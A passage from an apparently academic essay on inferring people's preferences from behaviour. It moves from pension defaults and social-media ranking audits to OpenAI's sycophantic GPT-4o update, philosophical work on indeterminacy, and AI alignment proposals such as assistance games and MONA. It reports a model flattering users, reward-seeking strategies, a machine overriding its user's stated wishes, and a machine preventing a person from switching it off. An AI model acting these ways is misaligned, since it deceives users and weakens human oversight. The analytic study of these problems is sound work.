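Employees may also choose badly when they choose for themselves. Economists disagree about whether people save too little for retirement, and the same choices fit either view. Suppose the twenty employees who would choose 3 per cent underestimate what they will need and would be better off at 6 per cent. A preset of 6 per cent then harms nobody, and making everyone choose is worse for every value of π. Goldin and Reck reach a similar conclusion for the real firm. If its employees save too little for reasons unrelated to the preset, the best policy shifts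 away from making them choose and towards presetting a fairly high rate.

*Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) describes the same ambiguity in decisions about health insurance and social programmes. Someone who does not claim a benefit she is entitled to may be avoiding a real burden or making a mistake. A government that assumes she is avoiding a burden will leave her alone or simplify the form, while one that assumes she is making a mistake may enrol her automatically. All these recommendations come from models fitted to choices, so they show how much depends on π, but not which policy made anyone better off.

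### Predicting what people click

An employer rarely changes its pension plan, and somebody can read the reasoning behind the change. A recommendation system chooses what to show each user many times a day, usually by predicting what she will do. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that developers often confuse predicting behaviour with finding out what people want. They call a task an inversion problem if its goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only behaviour.

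Inferring a user's preferences from clicks has been compared to using sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return. The commander can convert those times into distances only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Similarly, a developer can convert clicks into preferences only by knowing the user's planner, which is how the user's preferences lead to actions.

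Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. She wants to eat Doritos but also wants her clothes to fit, and she can't resist any that are in front of her, so she has always bought just a few small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that she will eat any Doritos in front of her, and replaces the small bags with more and more large ones. She ends up eating many more than she wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the manufacturer profits only if she enjoys the pantry in the long run, so the mistake comes from treating what she eats as what she wants, rather than from any attempt to exploit her.

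More data about what she eats would improve the pantry's predictions without correcting this mistake. Her shopping habits from before the pantry arrived might correct it, because someone who wanted as many Doritos as she could eat would probably have bought large bags. Those habits are the same kind of evidence as Ada's morning request to keep the cake in the kitchen, but a pantry that only observes meals has no data about them.

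An independent standard lets us measure how far a good prediction can be from the truth. The rules of baseball define the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call strikes in a shorter, wider oval. A machine trained on their calls would learn the oval, and anyone with the rulebook could measure the error. Preferences have no comparable standard. Kleinberg and colleagues take a person's preferences to be what she would choose if she chose more deliberately and consciously, but they concede that we can never hope to measure true preferences and that it is unclear what doing so would mean. They also acknowledge that automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones in familiar situations where people have had plenty of practice. Their standard is therefore another normative assumption, though probably a good one for choices about snacks.

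### Facebook friends and hurried choices

Besides the fictional pantry, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a 2022 audit of Facebook by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan. Facebook's news feed ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them. For white users in the United States, it ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and it did the reverse for Black users. For Hindu users in India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked how much they would like to see various posts, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

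The audit included further evidence on whether people merely gave the respectable answer. Adding friends is a more deliberate decision, and the rankings from Facebook's friend-suggestion algorithm did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender, adding time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the news feed had learned from automatic reactions that users would not endorse on reflection.

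This evidence is stronger than a gap between clicks and survey answers, because the experiment changed the supposed cause of the error and the behaviour changed with it. But it doesn't exclude every rival interpretation. Some people may prefer posts from their own group and conceal this when they have time to think. They would also show more bias under time pressure, and they would give the same survey answers as people whose bias is an error. On this interpretation, the news feed reflected what those users really wanted, though it is hard to see why a platform should therefore serve the preferences they show when hurried.

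Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing several kinds of behaviour to estimate what people would do on reflection. Clicking is more automatic than finishing an article or writing a comment, so a large difference between these behaviours suggests that clicks are misleading. Suppose automaticity is scored from 0 (fully deliberate) to 1 (fully automatic), and a user treats her own group and another differently by 18 percentage points in an action that scores 0.9 and by 10 points in one that scores 0.5. A straight line through these results predicts no gap at a score of 0, which would mean that she has no bias on reflection. A curve that levels off could fit both results and predict a gap of 6 points there. Kleinberg and colleagues note that only a psychological theory could justify extending either one beyond the observed actions.

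They don't think the correction has to be perfect. People click on the first few search results partly because those results are at the top, even when lower ones are better. Eye-tracking studies measured this effect, and search engines could then give less weight to clicks on results they had placed first. This worked without a full account of what searchers want, because the error had one measurable cause. They also suggest surveying a small sample of users and applying the findings to similar users elsewhere. A survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners regret their Doritos and that 18-year-old athletes mostly do not.

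### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of this kind, carried out on Twitter shortly before it became X. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply to them, retweet them, linger on them or engage in other ways. Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see the tweets this ranking gave them.

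In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers simultaneously collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This second list controls for people's choice of whom to follow, so any difference between the lists comes from the ranking. Participants then saw the tweets from both lists in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter and answered questions about its tone and how it made them feel.

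The table gives the main differences, in standard deviations of the answers about the most recent tweets. A positive number means the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose scored higher than the most recent ones.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
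| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of her political opponents | −0.17 |

Participants wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones overall, but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones. Both effects are small. If the answers followed a normal distribution, participants would want a randomly chosen ranked tweet more than a randomly chosen recent one about 52 per cent of the time, and about 45 per cent of the time for political tweets. These percentages are a rough guide because the scale had only three answers (yes, indifferent and no).

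Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks their tweets by predicted engagement. Someone who judged only by engagement would therefore conclude that the ranking serves users well, including when it shows them political tweets. The survey weakly supports this conclusion for tweets in general but contradicts it for political ones. Engagement and survey answers therefore lead to different conclusions about what users prefer for political tweets but not for tweets in general, and the difference is modest.

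The audit can't measure how much regret the ranking causes, because it compares the ranking with a list of recent tweets rather than the best list available. Milli and colleagues came a little closer to that comparison in an exploratory analysis. They selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty she had judged. These lists were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, and they made readers feel happier. But they were less partisan almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. They contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards her opponents. Their effect on how readers felt about either group did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking.

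It is unclear whether a platform should optimize for these answers. A user who says no to tweets from her opponents may have a considered wish to avoid them, or may be reacting to the rude ones she has just read. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil tweets from the other side, which may have been rare in such a small pool. Both explanations predict the same answers about the twenty tweets, but a machine that uses the first will remove her opponents' tweets altogether, while one that uses the second will look for more civil ones.

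The answers also left room for choice because many tweets had the same score. Milli and colleagues first broke ties at random, then tried favouring tweets without hostility to the reader's opponents. The second method greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side. Both lists match participants' stated preferences equally well, so choosing between them required a view about what is good for people or for public debate.

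The results also conflict with the Facebook audit in one respect. Ranking posts by what people said they wanted would have shown Facebook users more posts from the other racial or religious group, but it showed Twitter users fewer from the other political group. Milli and colleagues take this to mean that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. A developer who had learned from Facebook that clicks exaggerate people's loyalty to their own group would have been wrong to correct for the same exaggeration in politics.

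The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and judging twenty tweets one by one is unlike scrolling past them. The audit also doesn't show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite research by Guess and colleagues (2023), who changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked people's feeds and found no significant effect on their hostility to the other party between two weeks and three months later. Other studies have also failed to find long-term changes in people's beliefs. Such experiments can miss slower effects, since a ranking that rewards angry posts may lead people to write more of them, which would change the comparison group's feeds too. They also measure something different from the survey, because a feed can waste someone's time without changing her politics.

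### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then powered its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

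OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which score answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations also contributed, though OpenAI has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

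A thumbs-up may mean that an answer helped the user, or only that the user enjoyed reading it. For most requests, the two readings predict the same clicks, because people enjoy getting a correct recipe or working code. They predict different clicks when the most helpful answer is unwelcome. Optimizing for thumbs-ups produces more of whatever earns them, including answers that are pleasing but unhelpful, just as optimizing for the small reward models' scores eventually lowered the gold score.

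Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with others. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly."

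The A/B test had a control group, but it measured ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the chatbot, which are all similar to the signal that OpenAI had just started to optimize. If people rate agreeable answers highly, both the training and the test will favour an agreeable model, and running the test on more users would make the company more confident without correcting this bias. The testers who had doubts were using different evidence, their own judgement of how a helpful assistant should behave.

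The incident is weak evidence about how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial when tested individually, and has not published a comparison with the same update without that signal. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, which described its conclusions as an early assessment and gave no figures for how many people the update harmed or how badly. Someone could argue that the users in the A/B test were right and that people simply like a warmer chatbot. OpenAI rejected that reading because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. That reason is defensible, but it comes from the company's principles and not from the feedback.

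The company also says it had not fully recognized how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. A thumbs-up was a reasonable guide to whether people's code worked, but when they asked about their marriages, it showed whether they liked the answer. The two interpretations of a thumbs-up, that the answer was helpful and that the user liked it, diverged because users asked different questions, without anyone redesigning the button or building a new environment.

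In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help a person who enjoys an answer but regrets it within a week. It would help someone less if months of agreement from the chatbot had persuaded her that her worst decisions were sound. She would report that she was satisfied, and she might have reported the same if the chatbot had advised her well.

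## How to act when interpretations disagree and perhaps no fact decides

A machine that works from interpretation B leaves the cake within Ada's reach every evening. If interpretation A is correct, she loses 2 each time. But if no fact decides between A and B, it is hard to say what the machine has got wrong. The theorems and experiments can't settle this, because they assume that one reward function is the true one and measure regret against it.

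Plausibly, no fact decides which interpretation is right. Ada may value both her enjoyment of the evening and her health, without any fact about how much of one is worth how much of the other. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that choosing between conflicting values is a case of choosing under indeterminacy. If so, A and B might both be acceptable ways of making Ada's values precise.

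### Whether the machine has made a mistake

One answer is that the machine made no mistake, because no fact makes either interpretation the right one. A critic who says that Ada lost 2 on Tuesday is measuring by A, and has no better grounds for using A than the machine had for using B.

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a theory that supports much of this answer. In his main example, adapted from Peter van Inwagen, a man called Alpha is about to enter a device called the Cabinet. The person who comes out, called Omega, will be so changed that it is indeterminate whether he is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him an investment that costs about $100 now and will pay Omega thousands.

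| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha invests | 100 | −100 |
| Alpha refuses | 10 | −90 |

Williams calls each acceptable way of settling an indeterminate question a sharpening. Investing is best on one sharpening and refusing on the other, and he holds that Alpha may do either. Anyone who called Alpha irrational for investing would be taking a side on whether Alpha is Omega, a question with no answer. Alpha therefore has "immunity from neutral rational criticism". Williams compares Alpha to someone whose act the law no longer punishes, whether or not it is still illegal.

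The comparison with the law shows that immunity is weaker than innocence. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, discusses cases where it is indeterminate what someone morally ought to do. Suppose you remember exactly what you said to Mary at a party, and it was a borderline case of promising to vote for her. You now prefer Fred's policies. If what you said was a promise, you ought to vote for Mary, so it is indeterminate whether voting for Fred is wrong. Williams proposes that you may do anything that is not determinately wrong. On this view the machine was allowed to leave the cake out, but it is still indeterminate whether doing so was wrong, so nobody can truthfully say that it did nothing wrong.

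One can also argue that the machine has wronged Ada whichever interpretation we use. Williams points out that someone who settles an indeterminate question arbitrarily has to admit that he could easily have settled it the other way, so by his own lights he reached the right act by an unreliable process. That unreliability is a fault in the agent, not in the act. Williams thinks moral agents avoid such decisions where they can. If the machine could have asked Ada and didn't, we can criticize it for that without preferring A to B. Ada might also reasonably think that how she balances cake against health is for her to decide.

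Suppose a bakery built the machine, and it settles every case of this kind in favour of more cake. The rule Williams calls Caprice would allow this, because it permits any act that is best on some sharpening. He notes that it even allows an agent to stick dogmatically to one sharpening, so he adds a second rule, Randomize, which requires the agent to choose each act with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. The bakery's machine breaks this second rule because of how it chose, but the rule doesn't determine where the cake should have gone.

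### If one interpretation is right

Realists about the mind give a simpler answer. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume for their argument that there is a fact about what a person believes and desires, and that an interpreter succeeds only by finding it. They contrast this with views on which an interpreter projects beliefs and desires onto a person, or constructs them. For a realist, if A is correct, the machine that uses B is wrong and Ada's loss of 2 is real, even if nobody could have discovered it. The machine's designers may still be blameless.

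The realist can also treat the choice as an ordinary risk. If Alpha's survival were a matter of chance, with probability one half, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing one of −40, so he should invest. Williams denies that we can average in this way when the question is indeterminate. Some philosophers disagree, including Timothy Williamson, who holds that even vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On his view, what we call indeterminacy is a kind of ignorance, so Alpha could average.

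A machine will usually not know whether a fact decides between its interpretations, and Williams says we still need a theory for cases that combine ignorance with indeterminacy. Until we have one, it seems safer for the machine to assume there is a fact. If it is wrong, it will ask Ada some questions that have no answer, but if it wrongly assumes there is no fact, it will stop looking for evidence that could have prevented a real loss.

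### Keeping to an arbitrary choice

Arbitrary choices can also conflict with each other. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. Accepting is best if Omega is not Alpha, so Caprice seems to permit it. But Alpha then ends up with 5 or −95, which is 5 worse on both sharpenings than the 10 or −90 he would have had if he had refused at the start. An assistant could do the same to Ada if it bought a stand to keep the cake on the table because of B, then returned the stand at a loss the next day because of A. Williams concludes that later choices have to fit earlier ones. This requirement resembles Davidson's condition that an interpreter must keep to one scheme, and it would be harder to meet if one copy of the assistant ordered the groceries and another laid the table.

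The philosopher Adam Elga raised a further difficulty. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha an extra 1 to decide in five minutes instead of now. Waiting keeps both options open, so he should obviously take the money. But Alpha knows he will then choose at random. So if Omega is Alpha, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 he gets by investing now. If Omega is not Alpha, waiting is worth −94, which is less than the −90 he gets by refusing now. Waiting is best on neither sharpening, so the theory seems to forbid it. This would be a serious defect in a rule for machines, since waiting is often the most helpful thing a machine can do.

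Williams offers several replies and thinks two are stable. In the first, Alpha can judge each step by whether it belongs to a complete plan that is best on some sharpening, and every such plan includes waiting. He then needs only a record of which sharpenings his past choices have ruled out. In the second, choosing can change what Alpha believes. When he invests, he makes up his mind that he is Omega, although he knows he has no grounds for it. Williams finds this view attractive but controversial.

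Building the second reply into a machine would be unwise. After leaving the cake out once, the machine would be convinced that Ada has the values in B, and would have less reason to listen if she complained. A record of past choices would keep it just as consistent and would be easier to erase than a conviction.

Under both replies, Alpha still may not settle the matter by flipping a coin, even for extra money, because the calculation for the coin is the same as Elga's and involves no later choice. Williams accepts this result, which he finds puzzling, and sees no argument that it is wrong. He distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to use a random device. It is unclear whether this distinction applies to software, since a program normally chooses at random by using a random-number generator.

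### Hedging

A machine that treats its interpretations as rival hypotheses can hedge between them. One method is minimax regret, in which the machine finds each option's largest regret under any interpretation and picks the option for which this is smallest. The largest regret is 3 for putting the cake away and 2 for leaving it within reach, so the machine leaves it within reach.

If we double every number in A, including the impulse, fruit is worth 12, cake is worth 8 and the impulse adds 10. Ada still takes the cake when it is within reach (18 against 12) and the fruit when it isn't (12 against 8), so no prediction changes. But the regret of leaving the cake out is now 12 − 8 = 4, while the regret of putting it away is still 3. A machine using minimax regret would now put the cake away.

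Assigning probabilities to the interpretations doesn't avoid this. With the original numbers, a machine that maximizes expected value leaves the cake out unless it gives A a probability above 0.6. After the doubling, the threshold falls to about 0.43. A machine that thinks A and B equally likely will change its plan just because A's values are written in different units. Davidson was right that this freedom of scale is harmless within a single interpretation, but it matters when a machine weighs one interpretation against another.

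Economists and philosophers face the same problem when they compare the strength of different people's preferences. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, considers two friends who want to exercise together, but one prefers running and the other walking. It would help to know whose preference is stronger, but their choices alone can't settle this, because each friend's values can be rescaled without changing the choices they predict. Many economists have concluded that such comparisons make no sense.

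Williams thinks we can compare how strongly different people want things, using felt pleasure and displeasure as the common scale. He imagines two people who make the same choices in every situation. One dislikes nearly everything and picks the least bad option, while the other enjoys nearly everything and picks the best. Williams assumes that everyone has the same range of possible feelings. A rational person's desires should be connected to these feelings, so we can say that the second person wants to go running, for example, more than the first does.

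This might give a machine a reason not to double A's numbers, because Ada's mild pleasure in fruit would no longer fit the strength of the desire. But the machine might still not know whether A or B is correct. Williams himself describes someone who enjoys a piece of chocolate, decides to save the rest, and then absent-mindedly eats another piece. He uses the example to show that pleasure can direct what people do without involving their beliefs and desires, and Ada's impulse may work in the same way. The machine would also have to measure her feelings, which is hard to do by watching her at dinner.

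Another solution is to use something the interpretations agree on. Under both A and B in their original form, fruit is worth 2 more to Ada than cake she has to fetch. If we require this difference to be the same under both, we can't double A's numbers alone. But we could just as well require the gap between the best and worst desserts to be the same. That gap is 2 under A and 5 under B, and equalizing it reverses the advice again, as the table shows. The table also includes a compromise, in which the machine puts out a small slice of cake worth 5.5 to Ada under A and 8 under B.

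| How we scale A and B | Largest regret, whole cake within reach | Largest regret, cake put away | Largest regret, small slice | Best of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2 | 3 | 1 | Within reach |
| A's numbers doubled | 4 | 3 | 1 | Put away |
| Equal gap between best and worst | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | Put away |

The slice has the smallest of these regrets on every row, and it remains the best choice if we multiply A's numbers by any factor between 0.5 and 6. The freedom to choose the scale causes the most trouble when a machine has to take one side or the other. If it can find a good compromise, it may not need a precise scale.

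Williams's theory rules out the slice if no fact decides between A and B. The slice is second best under both, so it is determinately true that some other option is better, although it is indeterminate which. He accepts the same consequence in a more serious case, where it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive or dead. Doctors may then give her an excellent, expensive treatment or none at all, but not a cheap and mediocre one. Many people would probably rather reject the theory. A helper who is certain to do nearly as well as possible seems more considerate than one who picks a side arbitrarily and may do much worse.

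Ruth Chang's work on conflicting values suggests a different problem for hedging. Someone torn between giving to an arts charity and giving to a homeless charity usually stays torn even if one of them would get an extra penny. If the two options had equal expected value, the penny would settle the choice. Williams notes that this counts against treating such indecision as a matter of probabilities. Likewise, a machine that gives A a probability of exactly 0.6 would put the cake away because the fruit was slightly riper than usual, which seems a poor reason if Ada herself is torn.

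The most damaging objection to minimax regret is that its result depends on which interpretations the machine considers, however implausible. If we add reversed B, on which Ada always takes the worst dessert available, leaving the cake out has a regret of 3 under it, so the two placements now have the same largest regret. A machine that hedges between interpretations therefore still needs normative assumptions to exclude absurd interpretations and to put the remaining ones on a common scale.

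### Acting only where interpretations agree

A more cautious machine could compare each possible change with what would happen without the machine, and make the change only if it isn't a loss under any interpretation. This avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying A's numbers by 2 doesn't turn a loss into a gain. For Ada, the machine could buy fresher fruit, but it would leave the cake where she put it.

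Williams gives a reason to prefer options that the interpretations agree on, even when no fact decides between them. Suppose you have promised to bring something blue to a bowerbird, which collects blue things. You could bring a blue spoon or a fork whose color is on the border between blue and green. His theory permits bringing the fork, since doing so is not determinately wrong. But he says a moral agent will bring the spoon, because that is the only reliable way to keep the promise.

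This approach fails if the list includes a reversed interpretation, because every improvement under B is a loss under reversed B, so the machine could do almost nothing. Even with a sensible list, the approach preserves whatever situation the machine starts from. If A is correct and Ada has had cake within reach every evening for years, the machine will never help her. Sometimes there is no existing situation to preserve. The cafeteria director has to display something prominently, and a machine that lays a new table has to put the cake somewhere.

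Staying close to familiar behaviour is another form of caution. In Jessica Taylor's proposed method, quantilization, a machine ranks the actions a person might ordinarily take and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. However mistaken the ranking is, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. This protects people from disasters that are very rare in ordinary life, but it wouldn't protect Ada, because the machine could harm her just by making a familiar situation more frequent. Suppose cake is within reach on half of her evenings, so that under A she loses 1 on average. A machine that ranks the evenings by B and picks from the top half will put cake within reach every evening, and under A she will lose 2.

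### Staying uncertain and asking

Hedging and caution both use the interpretations a machine already has, but it could instead treat its uncertainty as a reason to learn more. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which a machine treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete statement of it. The designer chose a reward function that worked well in the training environment. If that environment contained grass and dirt but no lava, many values for lava would have worked equally well, so the machine should remain uncertain about lava and plan cautiously around it. On the same principle, a machine that had only seen a woman order a surprise menu of fish or meat would stop ordering when the fish ran out.

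Such a machine keeps track of which of its values are guesses, but it may avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. If it plans for the worst case, it also has to compare values under different reward functions, which raises the problem of scale again.

In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a machine both aim to maximize the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine learns about it from what she does and says. Suppose the machine gives A and B a probability of one half each. Leaving the cake out is then worth (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 on average, and putting it away is worth 6. If Ada answers honestly and accurately, the machine can put the cake away under A and leave it out under B, which averages (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5. The machine should therefore ask her, unless the trouble of answering would lower her reward by more than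 1. Doubling A's numbers raises the value of her answer from 1 to 1.5. The scale of A's numbers affects how much trouble a question is worth, but asking never makes the plan worse if it is no trouble.

Assistance games have worked beyond toy examples. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build in the video game Minecraft, in a version with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and people needed significantly fewer actions to complete their buildings with its help. But in an assistance game there is always a fact about the person's goal, and the assistant's only difficulty is finding it out. The result therefore doesn't show what such a machine would do if no fact decided between its interpretations.

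Ada's answer also helps only if the interpretations predict different answers. Amended A, on which the impulse already affects her in the morning, predicts that she will ask for the cake to be left within reach, as B does. Suppose the machine gives amended A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Leaving the cake out is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5, and putting it away is worth 6. Ada's request doesn't change these probabilities, because both interpretations predicted it. The machine therefore puts the cake away against her wishes, and repeating the request won't change its decision.

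A machine that defers to people only because it expects to learn from them will stop deferring when it has nothing more to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this the problem of fully updated deference. If the machine's list of interpretations leaves out the truth, it can have nothing more to learn and still be wrong. With the right list, its refusal to defer would be fine, since a good friend also sometimes refuses a request. Andrew Garber and colleagues found a related limit in a game where a person can switch the machine off. Even when the person is perfectly rational, a machine that knows things she doesn't will sometimes do best by preventing her from using the switch.

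If no fact decides between A and B, Ada can't reveal which is correct. The machine may still be right to ask her, because her answer can settle the question even though there is no fact for it to report. Williams describes people who have to make up their own minds about indeterminate questions and then stick to their answers. When the question is about Ada's values, it seems better for her to decide than for the machine to decide for her. Her answer then has authority even if both interpretations predicted it. In an assistance game it has no such authority, because the machine treats everything she says as evidence.

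### Doing what the person would endorse

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed building machines that give a person's judgement this kind of authority. His approval-directed agent predicts how highly a person would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't have to work out what she values, or which of her choices are errors.

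Let *E*(*a*) be the machine's prediction of how Ada would rate action *a* after reflection. If two interpretations predict the same ratings, they give the same *E*, so predictive equivalence is enough to ensure that the machine does the same thing whichever one it uses. This works because the machine uses an interpretation only to predict, so it never separates the values from the planner that came with them. If A is amended so that the impulse would still affect Ada's considered rating, the machine leaves the cake out, as it would under B, even though this is a mistake according to amended A.

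However, the equivalence also has to cover what Ada would say about actions she has never considered, after more thought than she has ever given to dessert. A and B predict the same dessert choices but different answers about these actions. This disagreement is about a prediction, so someone could in principle test it by giving her time to reflect. No similar test could distinguish a true value from an error that fits all the same behaviour.

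In practice nobody can test most of these predictions, because Ada cannot reflect at length on every action. A machine would have to extrapolate from her hurried or moderately careful judgements to much more careful ones. Reward models that are about equally accurate on familiar answers often disagree about unfamiliar ones, and models of a person's considered judgement could do the same. The machine would then seek out actions that its own model rates too highly.

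Designers can limit that search. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method called MONA, which trains a machine to look only one step ahead and relies on an overseer to judge whether each step is likely to turn out well. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step strategies for gaining reward in unintended ways, and MONA avoided them. But a machine trained this way can't use a good long-term plan unless the overseer can recognize the value of the plan's first step, so it may do less for people than an optimizer with the right values would.

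Christiano had earlier proposed a more ambitious scheme, in which a machine's goal is whatever a person would write down after reflecting for a very long time in ideal conditions. Philosophers call this approach indirect normativity, because the designers specify a procedure for choosing the goal instead of the goal itself. The designers must then decide what counts as reflection. Ada might want the cake kept in the kitchen after an hour's thought, but within reach after a month's thought, if she concluded that she had worried too much about her health. Her verdict could also depend on whom she talked to, which facts she learned first and whether she was hungry. If reasonable procedures lead to different verdicts, there may be no fact about which one is her considered verdict.

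Designers also have to decide whether to use Ada's reflective judgement from before or after the machine influences her. If a machine can change what she wants, she may sincerely endorse the change afterwards. A machine that maximizes her later endorsement could then succeed by manipulating her, so it should instead rely on a prediction of how she would judge the change before it intervenes. But permanently holding her to her judgement from before the machine arrived would prevent her from ever learning that she was wrong. Someone has to decide which influences teach her and which manipulate her, and this requires the same kind of normative assumption that a machine needs to separate values from errors.

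People are at least used to arguing about such questions. They have views about how long someone should think before a serious decision and who should be present, but few have views about the size of Ada's impulse. Ada could also choose the procedure herself in advance, but she would have to choose it before reflecting in the way it requires.
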